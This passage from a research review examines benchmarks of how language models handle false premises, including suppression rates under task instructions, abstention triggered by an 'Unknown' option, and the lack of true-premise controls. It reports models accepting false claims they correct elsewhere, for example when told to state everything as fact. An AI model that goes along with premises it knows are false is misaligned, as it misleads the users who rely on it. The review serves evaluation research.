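FLEX also has no questions with true presuppositions. It could have paired the question about the audience's applause after Lars Klingbeil's speech at the CDU conference with one about a speech he actually gave at his own party's conference. Without such questions, GPT-4o's 84% could partly reflect a general tendency to deny claims about politicians. Mistral's 2.4% is easier to interpret, since a model that accepts nearly every false claim either isn't checking them or lacks the knowledge to do so.

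### Putting a false premise inside a task

People often mention a false premise while asking for something else. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested eight models on 300 requests with false premises, first alone and then with added details about the user, the format and what to leave out. When asked to describe the features of the Tesla Model S at its launch in 2008, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the car launched in 2012. When the same request added that the answer was for a literature review, should be in LaTeX and should stick to the outline, the model accepted 2008.

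Chen and colleagues wrote up to ten versions of each task. They defined the suppression rate as the share of premises corrected in the plain request that the model fully accepted in at least one of these versions. It ranged from 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 89.6% for GPT-5.1.

This standard is demanding because a model that accepted a premise in a random 20% of versions would have an 89% chance of accepting it at least once in ten. In another experiment, the researchers tested each addition separately and then all together. The last column below shows the share of all 300 premises that models accepted when the additions were combined.

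| Model | Corrected in the plain request | Suppressed in at least one task version | Accepted in the combined condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

The combined condition gives a better idea of how often a typical task request would go wrong, and the effect is still large. Without any additions, GPT-5.1 accepted only 0.7% of the premises.

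Some of the additions discourage corrections, so they are not neutral changes of wording. GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of false premises with a 50-word limit, 61.0% when the prompt also included an instruction not to verify the basics, and 90.0% with an instruction to state everything as fact without caveats. A model could detect the error and still follow that last instruction. The rate fell to 38.0% with a stronger prompt that included an instruction to ignore safety guidelines. Chen and colleagues suggest that this wording triggers the model's training to refuse.

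A length limit is closer to a pure change of wording. On its own, it raised acceptance of false premises from 0.7% to 9.0% for GPT-5.1 and from 3.3% to 24.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the increase. In a test that also included a mild instruction to stick to the task, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 14.7% of false premises with no limit, 29.3% with a 50-word limit and 39.5% with a 3,000-word limit.

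Chen and colleagues argue that the models still detect the error but do not act on it. They studied 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected in the plain request but accepted in a task. The activations at the words of the premise were almost identical in both cases, and the model's surprisal at those words had a correlation of 0.96. The task therefore barely changed how the model processed the premise, but a true premise might produce equally similar activations in the same two settings, so the similarity does not show that the activations register an error. The correction in the plain request is stronger evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge, though a model that objects too readily would also produce it.

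The researchers then used 30 other pairs of prompts to compute a difference-of-means "correction direction" pointing from task versions to plain ones. Adding this direction raised Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate on the 134 premises from zero to 58.2%, counting partial doubts as corrections. Its accuracy on a sample of a general reasoning test fell from 77.6% to 61.0%.

Both prompts in each of the 30 pairs contained the same false premise, so the direction cannot come from a difference between true and false premises. It reflects the presence of the task and the kind of reply the model is about to give. Adding it could also make the model dispute true premises, but Chen and colleagues did not test prompts with true premises.

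### Offering "unknown" as an answer

The list of permitted answers can also affect how often a model declines to answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, using logic problems that state some facts and ask whether a conclusion is true or false. The problems contain no false premises, so the results apply to premise detection only by analogy. In a later revision, they test DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 500 problems from each of the datasets FLD and FOLIO, all of which have definite answers.

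Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems. They chose it for 39% to 69% of the problems in FLD, which a program generated, and 15% to 22% of those in FOLIO, which people wrote. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" changed this rate by at most 6.2 points.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention and that models may have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. But a model could sensibly guess that a third option in a true-or-false question means "neither". One model explained that it was using the irrelevant word as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The models also chose "Unknown" much more often for problems that had no determinate answer, so the choice was not arbitrary.

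The researchers then removed the option to abstain and repeated the problems on which the models had used it. Accuracy averaged about 66%, which the researchers take as evidence that the models could have answered. However, guessing would have given 50%. If the models solved a share k of these problems and guessed on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k is about 0.32. On this simple assumption, the models could solve only about a third of these problems.

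Even so, the option made the models abstain on some problems they could solve. A prompt that offers "false premise" as a verdict could similarly raise the false-challenge rate. Researchers could measure this by giving a model the same matched pairs with and without that verdict option. The effect may depend on the type of question, since the models chose "Unknown" only 0.2% to 7.4% of the time on ordinary multiple-choice questions that offered it alongside four other options.

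### Tests in which every premise is false

The dataset *MultiHoax* has 700 multiple-choice questions, each with a false premise that takes several steps to find. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Those were the 2016 Games, where no Iranian won that event. The options are three real wrestlers and "I do not know". The last option is correct for every question in the dataset, so a program that always picked it would score 100% without reading the questions.

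The dataset's creators partly anticipated this problem. When a model chose "I do not know", they asked whether it lacked the knowledge to answer or thought the question contained false information, and they counted only the second reason as a successful detection. However, a model that always chose "I do not know" and gave the second reason would still score 100%. The paper describes no true-premise controls.

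| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Score on the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5% | 6% |

The paper does not make clear what the follow-up scores are percentages of. If GPT-4o received a follow-up only on the 23% of questions where it abstained, its 25% score cannot be a share of all 700 questions. If the scores are shares of each model's abstentions, GPT-4o abstained and then passed the follow-up on about 6% of all questions, and Claude did so on about 11%.

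The low scores show that the models were not choosing "I do not know" every time. The scores may also underestimate how often the models detected the error in the question. No option lets a model mark the question as wrong, so a model that detected the error might still choose the closest match. In the wrestling question, that would be Hassan Yazdani, who won gold at those Games in the 74 kg class.

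The same example could easily be turned into a control. Changing "125 kg" to "74 kg" makes the premise true and Yazdani the correct answer, and the four options stay the same. Some questions would be harder to repair, but a few hundred such pairs would be enough to measure how often models abstain when an answer exists.

Kirichenko and colleagues included answerable questions in AbstentionBench, but they used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels only 88% of the time. The models they tested are no longer current, and newer ones may do better or worse. Two models with extra training in reasoning had abstention scores 24% lower on average than the models they were based on.

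Chen and colleagues tested newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, only on false premises, so their results don't show how often these models wrongly challenge true premises. These models are no longer their companies' latest. The CREPE experiment included both kinds of premise but used two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Neither study shows how well a current frontier model tells true premises from false ones.

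Chen and colleagues' requests could supply much of the missing test, because each is labeled with what is false. Changing 2008 to 2012 in the request about the Tesla Model S would make its premise true, and both versions could appear alone and inside the same task. A model that checks premises should correct 2008 in both settings and accept 2012 in both. Invented events, such as a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, would have to be replaced with real ones, preferably equally surprising.
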